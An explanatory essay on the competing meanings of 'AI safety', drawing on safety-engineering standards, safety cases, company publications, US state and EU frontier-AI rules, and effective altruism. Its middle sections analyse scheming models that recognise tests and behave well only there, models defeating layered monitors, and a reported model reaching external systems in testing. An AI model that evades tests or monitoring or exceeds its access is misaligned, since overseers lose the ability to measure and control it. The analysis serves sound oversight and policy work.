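The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. Industries have their own versions of the standard, such as ISO 26262 for cars. The figures below come from lecture slides by the reliability engineer Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*. A glossary from the software company itemis gives the same figures.

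| Level | Systems needed at most about once a year: probability of failure when needed | Systems needed more often or constantly: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

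A constantly running system at level 4 has less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. Nobody can confirm this by watching one machine. If failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To be 95% confident that $\lambda$ is below $10^{-8}$ per hour, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. For hardware, they can overcome this problem by pooling records from many identical parts and adding backups.

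These figures apply only to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. itemis notes that probabilities aren't a meaningful way to assess mistakes in specifications or software, so the standard also sets requirements for how people develop the system. Rausand calls such mistakes systematic failures. They have a definite cause, and the only fix is to change the design or procedure that produced them.

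SMIRK's neural network will normally make the same mistake every time it processes the same image, so its errors are systematic. So even in automated braking, the table covers the sensors and circuits but not the part that recognises people. A separate automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It requires developers to test known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones.

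### A general-purpose model with the wrong goal

Now suppose a company wants to release a general-purpose model that can write software and act on the internet. The company worries that the model learned in training to make its work look finished instead of finishing it, and that it might do a lot of damage to hide this. The same steps are much harder here.

SMIRK's makers could describe the road and the weather, but a general-purpose model has no fixed context of use. Habli points out that developers often deliberately avoid stating one. A firm that builds a medical product on the model could state the product's context of use, but it usually can't inspect the model or its training data well enough to estimate the likelihood of harm.

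The hazard is the wrong goal, but the company also has to decide which of its results count, since the same wrong goal could produce a false invoice or crash a power grid. Feakins and colleagues observe that one influential paper on safety cases for AI considers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a wrong goal becomes hazardous only when its results reach that threshold, and who decides.

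The company then has to estimate the probability without the kind of failure statistics that exist for valves. It doesn't have thousands of identical models with decades of service to draw on, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts, which found that AI lacks the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees "available in other safety-critical domains".

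Test results do exist. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that cut "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, from over 10% to under 1%. They treat this as an example of risk reduction, which is reasonable if models behave the same way in tests as in real use. But suppose a model schemes with probability $f$ when it takes a situation to be real, recognises a fraction $q$ of tests, and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. Testers will then measure a rate of

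$$(1-q)\,f$$

A fall from 10% to 1% could mean that training removed nine-tenths of the scheming. It could also mean that the model now recognises nine-tenths of the tests and avoids scheming in those, but schemes as often as before when it doesn't detect a test. The measured rate would be the same in both cases, so the company would need other evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings. This problem didn't arise for SMIRK, because a pedestrian detector has no goals that passing a test would serve.

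Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also difficult. Feakins and colleagues note that if there is any chance of extinction, however small, both the severity and the risk seem to be infinite. They suggest that the British "ALARP" principle helps. It requires a company to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the company may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is worth any cost. ALARP therefore helps only once somebody has assigned extinction a finite severity, such as eight billion deaths.

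Mitigation depends on whether safeguards fail independently. Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if it cannot fail from the same cause as another layer. If a filter and a monitoring system each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will miss about one in 10,000. If they miss the same actions, both will miss one in a hundred. A model that looked for a way past both safeguards could make them fail together, even if they had seemed independent in ordinary use.

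Some of the method still works. The company can keep the model in a closed computer network, limit its permissions and record what it does without knowing the model's goal. But it can't reliably quantify the remaining risk.

### A 50% chance of a billion deaths

Yudkowsky's threshold for a "safe" AGI, at most a 50% chance that deploying it kills more than a billion people, is far looser than these standards. The weakest level of IEC 61508 lets a rarely used safety system fail at most one time in ten. A system that failed half the time would not qualify for any level, even if its failure could kill only one person. An AGI exactly at Yudkowsky's limit would kill at least 500 million people on average.

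The gap is even larger than these figures suggest. The standard limits how often a protective system fails when needed, and a plant usually has other protection as well, whereas Yudkowsky's figure is the probability of the disaster itself.

His threshold reflects how hard he thinks the problem is, not what risk the public would tolerate. He thinks a very powerful AGI built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, so getting the probability down to 50% would be most of the work. The forum post that adopts his threshold adds that anyone who managed this with a really useful system could probably make the risk far smaller. It compares the problem to a randomised calculation that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which programmers can easily make more reliable.

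The comparison isn't very reassuring, because programmers improve such a calculation by running it many times and taking the most common answer, and nobody could do that with a system whose wrong answer kills a billion people. The expectation might still be right for other reasons, for example because a team able to reach 50% would have to understand its system very well. But "safe" in this sense marks progress on a research problem, and an engineer would not certify a system on that basis.

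### How the word has stretched

Fearnley and Habli explain part of this confusion with "concept creep", a term from psychology that Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the way harm-related concepts expand over time. They can expand horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder ones. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant children deliberately and repeatedly picking on weaker children. The term has since spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to acts that are neither deliberate nor repeated.

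Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition and argue that the meaning of safety has gradually expanded both horizontally and vertically. Horizontally, it now includes existential risk and systemic injustices, such as biased loan decisions or the weakening of democracy. Vertically, the threshold for harm to health has dropped. Engineers used to count death, injury and severe psychological damage, while AI researchers also count anxiety, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology, since a conversational system can reach vulnerable people in ways that a drill or a pressure valve can't.

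They think a wider concept of safety encourages people who manage risks to look beyond the software to its users and its effects on society, and to notice how one risk affects another. They also think it could improve safety cases, because if "safety" might mean several things, a developer has to specify which harms it has reduced, for whom, and why it accepts the rest. This second claim seems optimistic, because a vague word also lets developers avoid being specific.

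The drawbacks include the overload and safetywashing described in the previous section. Fearnley and Habli also report quarrels within the field. Some people who work on reliable AI dislike the association with effective altruism and longtermism that came with concern about existential risk. When the boundaries between safety, ethics and governance blur, it is also harder to tell who should deal with a biased algorithm.

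The quotations they collect from governments, institutes and researchers are enough to show that the broad sense exists, but they don't measure how usage changed over time. Existential risk is a late addition to "safety" as engineers use the word, but it was part of "AI safety" from the beginning. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. It is also debatable whether extinction is a new kind of harm for engineers, who have always counted deaths. They reply that existential risk includes the loss of human control and autonomy, even if nobody dies.

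### Has the field neglected safety engineering?

Several specialists in system safety think AI researchers would have avoided some of their difficulties if they had used established methods. System safety is a branch of safety engineering that studies machines together with the people and organisations around them. One of its pioneers, Nancy Leveson, defines it as "the management of hazards", from finding them to eliminating or controlling them. Rismani and colleagues have applied safety engineering to the development of image generators, and Dobbe has used Leveson's work to criticise the International AI Safety Report.

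Dobbe argues that the report confuses safety with reliability. A single component can be reliable, but safety is a property of the whole system, including its users. An accurate face-recognition system, for example, can be dangerous in the hands of a government that persecutes a minority. A system can also be safe even if some of its components are unreliable. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can cope because they get new measurements and train for sudden changes.

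SMIRK supports his point. In the image tests, a box of the wrong size around a real pedestrian counted as a "false positive", though Borg and colleagues note that braking would still have been correct. They therefore needed to know more about the car than the network's error rate.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because safety requirements come from a particular use and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. He also cites Leveson's "curse of flexibility," the idea that software has few physical limits, so developers keep adding to it until nobody understands it. For dangerous jobs he would often prefer a simpler system built for the purpose. This is sensible advice for a hospital choosing software, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do about general-purpose models that companies are releasing anyway.

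Feakins and colleagues make the narrower complaint that AI researchers who write safety cases cite safety engineering but leave out much of its method. Engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. In AI, the argument is often that testers looked for dangerous behaviour just before release and didn't find any. The paper contrasts this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

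The usual reply is that these methods assume a system that isn't itself an agent. Unlike a crack in a turbine blade, a model with its own goals might hide from inspectors, and it might also look for the one failure its designers overlooked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly remark that autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues partly concede the point, since they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI and think mathematical proofs of correctness probably won't scale to such large networks.

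But the reply goes too far if it means that safety engineers have never dealt with agents. Leveson's discipline covers managers, operators and their interests, and people do hide mistakes and get round rules. AI adds a new kind of agent, one inside the machine, whose motives are unfamiliar and which may be better than its supervisors at finding gaps. That is a good reason to distrust clean test results, but hazard logs, limits on access and records of design decisions are useful whether or not the model has goals of its own.

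In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In August, OpenAI isolated its models more strictly, tightened their network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A safety engineer would recognise these measures, because most of them changed the system around the model and didn't require anyone to know why the model had reached the external systems.

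### Safety cases and incident reports by late 2026

Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. AI researchers took them up in earnest in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Britain's AI Security Institute has also published outlines of safety cases, including one for arguing that a model isn't capable of serious cyberattacks.

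In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

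In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. Its standard of acceptable risk is harder for an outsider to check. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows it to deploy a highly capable model once the risks are "sufficiently minimized". A group of OpenAI's own leaders advises on the safeguards, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

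Other companies can't easily build on this work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers do not give customers safety cases for their models. A carmaker can ask the supplier of a brake sensor for evidence about the sensor and use it to argue that the whole car is safe. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on a general-purpose model has to argue that the tool is safe without comparable evidence about the model.

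Incident reporting has also become more formal, partly because of legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) responds to rules in California and the European Union and draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. Under its incident plan, as summarised in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitoring, employees or users can raise an alarm, and a response team then contains the problem, looks for its root cause and handles reports to outsiders. After a plane crash, by contrast, an independent public body usually leads the investigation.

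## AI safety as compliance with rules and company policy

Few people outside the AI companies read a safety case or an incident plan. Most encounter "safety" when a chatbot refuses a request, and programmers who build apps on another company's model encounter it as a list of forbidden uses. Both groups could reasonably conclude that AI safety means the rules about what a model may say and do.

Anyone who has worked at an online platform has another reason to think of AI safety as compliance with rules, because platforms have "trust and safety" teams that moderate content and protect users from abuse. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) notes that social media companies began publishing safety pages while they were expanding and facing criticism. AI companies now publish similar pages about chatbots, so the older meaning of "safety" probably carried over.

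Some people worried about extinction noticed the problem early. A commenter on Yitz's September 2022 LessWrong post, *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater*, warned of a "potentially dangerous mismatch" between what researchers on extinction risk think they are doing and what the public sees.

### Four meanings inside one company

A company can use "safety" to mean its content rules, its trust and safety work, its published framework for dangerous capabilities, and its legal duties. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a flu virus spread more easily between people, the request could fall under both the content rules and the framework.

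**Content rules** determine which requests the chatbot should answer. For example, policy staff write a rule against helping with biological weapons, and engineers train the model to refuse such requests or add a filter that blocks them. The rule applies to everyone, so it will also stop some virologists with good reasons to ask.

**Trust and safety** staff are more interested in the user. One refused question may mean nothing, but forty rewordings of it from three accounts suggest someone is trying to get around the filter. The staff can close the accounts, contact the police and hear an appeal if the user had a legitimate reason to ask, as a virologist might. De and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of Clio, a system the company uses to find "coordinated, sophisticated misuse" that nobody would spot in a single conversation.

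**The risk framework** covers the model's abilities, which the company should have tested before this user arrived. Anthropic, for instance, tests whether a model could greatly help experts or non-experts create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards. A model too weak in biology to help anyone could stay below the threshold even if it never refused a question. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

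The company's lawyers check instead whether it has met its legal duties. If the chatbot answers the flu request in full but the user loses interest and does nothing, the safeguards have failed badly. This probably isn't a "critical safety incident" under California law, though, because nobody has been hurt. By contrast, a large company that promised in its framework to filter such requests but never installed the filter would have broken the law, even if no one had ever asked about flu.

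These kinds of work overlap, since a refusal may be one of the safeguards in a company's risk framework. But a request for a cruel joke about a religion would involve only the content rules and perhaps the trust and safety team, not the risk framework or state laws about catastrophes. People who know AI safety mainly from refusals may therefore have seen very little of what those laws cover.

### What three companies publish about safety

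De and colleagues studied how AI companies describe safety to the public, and presented the work at CHI 2026, a conference on how people interact with computers. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because these companies' chatbots are widely used. They searched each company's website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company and removed duplicates, marketing and other irrelevant material.

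The final collection had 75 documents, which De and colleagues classed as 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. All four meanings of safety appear in it. Examples include a Google policy on prohibited uses, reports of banned accounts, Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk and statements about complying with European privacy law.

They used critical discourse analysis, which means reading texts closely for how they assign authority and blame, including by what they leave out. De read a random sample, drafted labels, or "codes", such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", and discussed them with Lima. Both then independently coded five more documents from each company, revised the codes, and repeated this process twice. De coded the whole collection with the final list, then went through it again to look for rhetorical strategies, such as "Cautious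 Innovation" and the use of metaphors. Finally, the team compared patterns across documents.

De and colleagues' main finding is that the companies wrote a lot about responsibility but were vague about accountability. Responsibility here means a duty to prevent future harm, which the companies divided among themselves, governments and users. Accountability means having to explain and justify harm that has already happened, and the documents seldom made clear who would face consequences for it. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law because the wrong rules could "stifle innovation, or even reduce safety". Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

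The companies also described safety as work that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and used this to justify releasing its systems gradually and learning from how people use them. De and colleagues think such language lets companies excuse failures in advance. That may be so, but OpenAI's statement is also true, and an engineer would worry more about a company that denied it.

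De and colleagues are also suspicious of comparisons with other industries, such as Anthropic's comparison of its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. They argue that such comparisons make the companies look like the natural choice to manage a dangerous technology. A study of public documents can't establish whether Anthropic's comparison is misleading, because that depends on how thorough the evaluations are.

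"Responsibility", "accountability" and "mitigation" were among the seven search terms, which helps explain why they turned up as themes. The search terms don't explain why the companies were vague about accountability, but the study has no comparison group, and carmakers might be just as reluctant to discuss blame on their websites. De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and don't generalise beyond these companies. They finished collecting documents in July 2025, before California's governor signed the first of the state laws described below, so the study is mostly about promises that companies made voluntarily.

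### The dispute over Google's image generator

In early 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures showing America's founding fathers as Black. Nobody was in physical danger, but the pictures became part of an argument about AI safety. Albergotti (2024) explained in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that people had started to use the term to cover decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should show.

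This is partly because of how institutions organised the work. Google had recently moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team, so people who worked on bias joined a team with "safety" in its name. The US government's new AI Safety Institute was responsible for work ranging from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills.

Some of these choices can also be defended as safety on their merits. If somebody asks for pictures of a car mechanic, showing different kinds of people may counter a stereotype, and reducing that harm counts as AI safety on the broad definition. But the same variety is inaccurate in a picture of particular historical figures, even if the aim is good. Calling all of these choices "safety" makes it harder to say that the company simply got a picture wrong.

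Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wanted "different names" for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly. He guessed that people who work on bias were widening the term to kill off work on preventing extinction. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the confusion was deliberate and helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither gave evidence that anyone had blurred the term on purpose.

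Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the broad meaning was the original one. She said that academic researchers and trust and safety teams had worked on safe algorithms first, and that the British government tried to narrow the term to advanced systems. She seems to be right about how technology companies used "safety", but Yudkowsky has the better claim to the full phrase "AI safety", because people concerned with superintelligence used it early on. The two uses probably developed separately and came together when chatbot companies had to deal with both sets of problems.

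The dispute also shows why someone might support limits on dangerous information but oppose limits on opinions. Solana often criticises content moderation, but he thought preventing extinction was "obviously" different from choosing who appears in a picture. Instructions for spreading a virus can kill people whatever the politics of the person who follows them. An opinion usually does harm only by persuading somebody, and other people can argue against it. A company needs some knowledge of biology to block the instructions, but it has to take a side to block the opinion, and if millions of people use its chatbot, its choice could affect public debate.

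The distinction between facts and opinions is useful, but it doesn't settle every case. "Vaccines are a waste of time" is an opinion, while "this vaccine contains poison" is a false claim that might lead someone to refuse treatment. Some researchers also need access to dangerous information. A company that used this distinction would still have to make judgements that some users would resent.

Mixing the two kinds of limit creates a political problem. An attendee at a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti that one worry was that AI safety would become synonymous with "woke AI". Defenders of trust and safety work deny that it amounts to censorship, a charge that some politicians now make against AI safety as a whole. Techdirt's *Everyone Hates Trust & Safety, Everyone Needs Trust & Safety* (2025) calls trust and safety thankless but necessary work that lets more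 people benefit from the internet. That is a good defence of removing scams and threats, but it doesn't justify any particular rule about opinions.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text of California's law. That law covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

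Its definition of "catastrophic risk" is narrow. The developer's model must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
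- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and handles risks from its own staff's use of them. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

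Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It also requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and lets an office in the state's financial services department make further rules.

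Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act uses the same definition but makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
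| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even if no one is injured, it counts as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. This would cover some of the behaviour that alignment researchers fear most.

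None of these laws lists what a chatbot must refuse to say, and none deals with bias. Their meaning of "safety" is close to the Catastrophic Conception, although it applies to models that companies already sell. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the big developers operate in all three states.

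The European Union's rules are more demanding. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

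The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) deals with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Companies that sign it promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They may use less advanced methods only where these conclusively rule out systemic risk. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

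The American state laws mostly require a company to have a plan and follow it. The European code also requires the plan to keep up with the best available methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices", but companies still make the first judgement about which risks are acceptable.

### Paperwork, publicity and promises

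Critics of this kind of safety fear that companies will treat it as paperwork or publicity, a danger known as "safetywashing". De and colleagues don't rely on the word, but they similarly warn that companies can invite everyone to collaborate on safety while keeping the important decisions for themselves. A risk framework could serve the same purpose, since the company that publishes it also chooses the thresholds.

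The laws give critics some support. In California, a developer below the revenue threshold has to publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to assess how dangerous the model is. It only has to give the developer's website address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use.

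Large developers have to say much more about risk, but no state sets a level of danger that a model may not exceed. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise as little as possible. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and far less for the biggest developers. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

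Defenders of the laws reply that they make companies' promises easier to check and riskier to break. A company that quietly ignored a voluntary framework risked mainly embarrassment. California's attorney general can now sue a large developer for departing from its framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that weakens its framework in any important way must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger to the authorities, and the company may not punish them for it.

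Illinois goes further by requiring an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move away from relying on developers' own reports. The auditor can see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and must be paid the same whatever the result. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

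This answers the complaint about publicity better than the one about paperwork. An auditor in Illinois has to report whether the company "substantially complied" with the law and how good its internal controls are. If a company sets a threshold far too high but follows its framework exactly, the auditor could find that it complied. The European code's "state-of-the-art" requirement gives regulators more grounds to object. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would push developers towards "measurably safer practices", but did so within days of the code's publication.

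It is too early to know how much the American laws will change what companies do. California's emergency office does not have to start producing anonymised annual summaries of incidents until January 2027, and the first audits in Illinois are at least a year further off.

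## What effective altruism gave the field

State laws on frontier models and the frameworks AI companies publish deal mainly with rare catastrophes. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, attributes the frameworks' shape to the field's "calculus of catastrophic harms". Effective altruism strongly influenced this way of calculating harm.

Effective altruism gave AI safety a method for ranking problems, and later much of its charitable funding and many of its recruits. The field predates the movement. MIRI dates from 2000, while *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009. That year, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective.

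### How effective altruists rank causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes by three criteria. Scale is how much harm a problem does, neglectedness is how little other people are already doing about it, and tractability is how far extra work would help. They often combine the three in a formula:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

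The last term explains why effective altruists look for causes that few people fund. A $10 million grant increases the resources of a $20 million field by half, but increases a $1 billion field's by only 1%.

Human extinction scores high on scale, since it would kill everyone. It often scores high on neglectedness too, because it has never happened and politicians get no credit for preventing it. It scores lower on tractability, because nobody can tell whether a project has averted an extinction. But the formula multiplies the three terms, so a huge score on scale can make up for a poor one on tractability. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025), by Taillandier and two co-authors, concludes that effective altruists justify funding AI safety mainly by its possible reward, and less by how tractable it is.

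### An illustrative grant

Suppose a donor can give $10 million to a research group whose work would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is typical. Effective altruists would work out the grant's expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. With eight billion people alive, the grant saves

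$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000$$

expected lives, at $1,250 each. It will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a tiny chance of saving everybody.

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has in recent years estimated that its best charities, which do things like hand out mosquito nets, save a life for very roughly $5,000. By that estimate, the extinction grant is four times as good as the nets, and the two would be equally good if the grant cut the risk by one in four million.

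If the research group was too optimistic and the grant cuts the risk by only one in 100 million, it saves 80 expected lives at $125,000 each, 25 times the cost per life of the nets. No experiment could show which of the two probabilities is right. Estimates for health charities can also be badly wrong. Giving What We Can revised its figure for deworming pills in 2012 after significant errors were found in the underlying data. But researchers can at least check such estimates by running a trial and counting the results.

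Counting future generations changes the result. The table gives the cost per expected life, assuming 100 million births a year, which is somewhat fewer than today.

| Whose lives count | Grant cuts the risk by 1 in a million | Grant cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | $1,250 | $125,000 |
| Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | $93 | $9,300 |
| Also everyone born in the next million years | $0.10 | $10 |

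In the last row, the donor no longer needs to know which probability is right, because the grant easily beats the nets either way. This is why longtermists can take very unlikely catastrophes seriously. One researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute told Taillandier and colleagues that counting these "astronomical" quantities of future welfare had weighed against the movement's malaria and deworming work.

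The length of the future now matters as much as the probability did, and it is no easier to estimate. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction in every later century, it will last only about 1,000 years on average. That puts the donor in the middle row, where the grant does less good than the nets if the smaller probability is right. A more dangerous world therefore has less of a future to save, unless the danger soon passes. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is a loss if people who might have existed never do.

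Some people who work on AI risk don't need the ideas in the table's lower rows to justify their work. If they think extinction is fairly likely, protecting people alive today is a sufficient reason.

### Deciding who the experts are

Taillandier and colleagues combined three earlier studies, of tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety, and added new interviews to each. The AI part draws on archives and about 60 interviews, mostly with effective altruists, existential risk researchers, and transhumanists, who want to enhance humans through technology. They argue that effective altruists fund experts but also claim the authority to judge a field from outside, and sometimes to change who counts as an expert in it.

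They found this even in global health. Campaigners had coined the label "neglected tropical diseases" to draw attention away from HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which already had donors. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted malaria among the neglected diseases in his own ranking, arguing that it was still underfunded. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases. Another effective altruist told the researchers that in the movement "everybody is self-taught", but thought people had largely made up for it.

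The movement at first deferred to experts on AI, but later concluded that nobody had the relevant expertise. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend a grant to MIRI. He agreed with many of its most controversial views, but few of the people who "ought to know better" endorsed its mission. By 2015 he led Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which reversed the decision after what it called a "shallow investigation", consisting of informal talks with researchers and investors who had already warned about AI. Karnofsky said that Bostrom's book and the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference had changed his mind. He now thought no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

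Open Philanthropy then made grants to develop the expertise it couldn't find, including $30 million to OpenAI, which was a nonprofit at the time, and $14 million to MIRI.

Karnofsky had a point, because few computer science professors in 2015 had studied what a superhuman system might do. But his argument also implied that the most worried people were the best judges of whether to worry. Taillandier and colleagues show how he and others justified these decisions but don't assess whether the decisions were right.

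Some interviewees had moral reasons for joining the field or staying out. A graduate student doubted the arguments because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking more about the value of future people. A professor said that he might work on AI safety "if I were a better person", but that he would lose his funding and couldn't support as many students.

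### An "epistemic community"

The best-known study of the field's culture is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that the project began in 2022, when she and four colleagues at Princeton wanted to know who worked on AI safety and started by looking at the FTX Future Fund's grants. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, financed the fund until his exchange went bankrupt later that year. A summary from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists the four "sites" the researchers went on to examine.

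Effective altruism gave the field web forums and career advice. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, discuss it on a forum, and find a job through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement. 80,000 Hours ranked problems by the movement's three criteria, and its job board presented jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government as ways to reduce existential risk.

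The second site is forecasting, where predictions about when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to go wrong supply the probabilities for calculations like the one above. The third is research papers, many of which went straight onto forums without peer review. Ahmed says authors felt such urgency that they built on each other's work quickly. The last is prize competitions, which can bring in new people, though the funder chooses the question and pays whoever answers it best.

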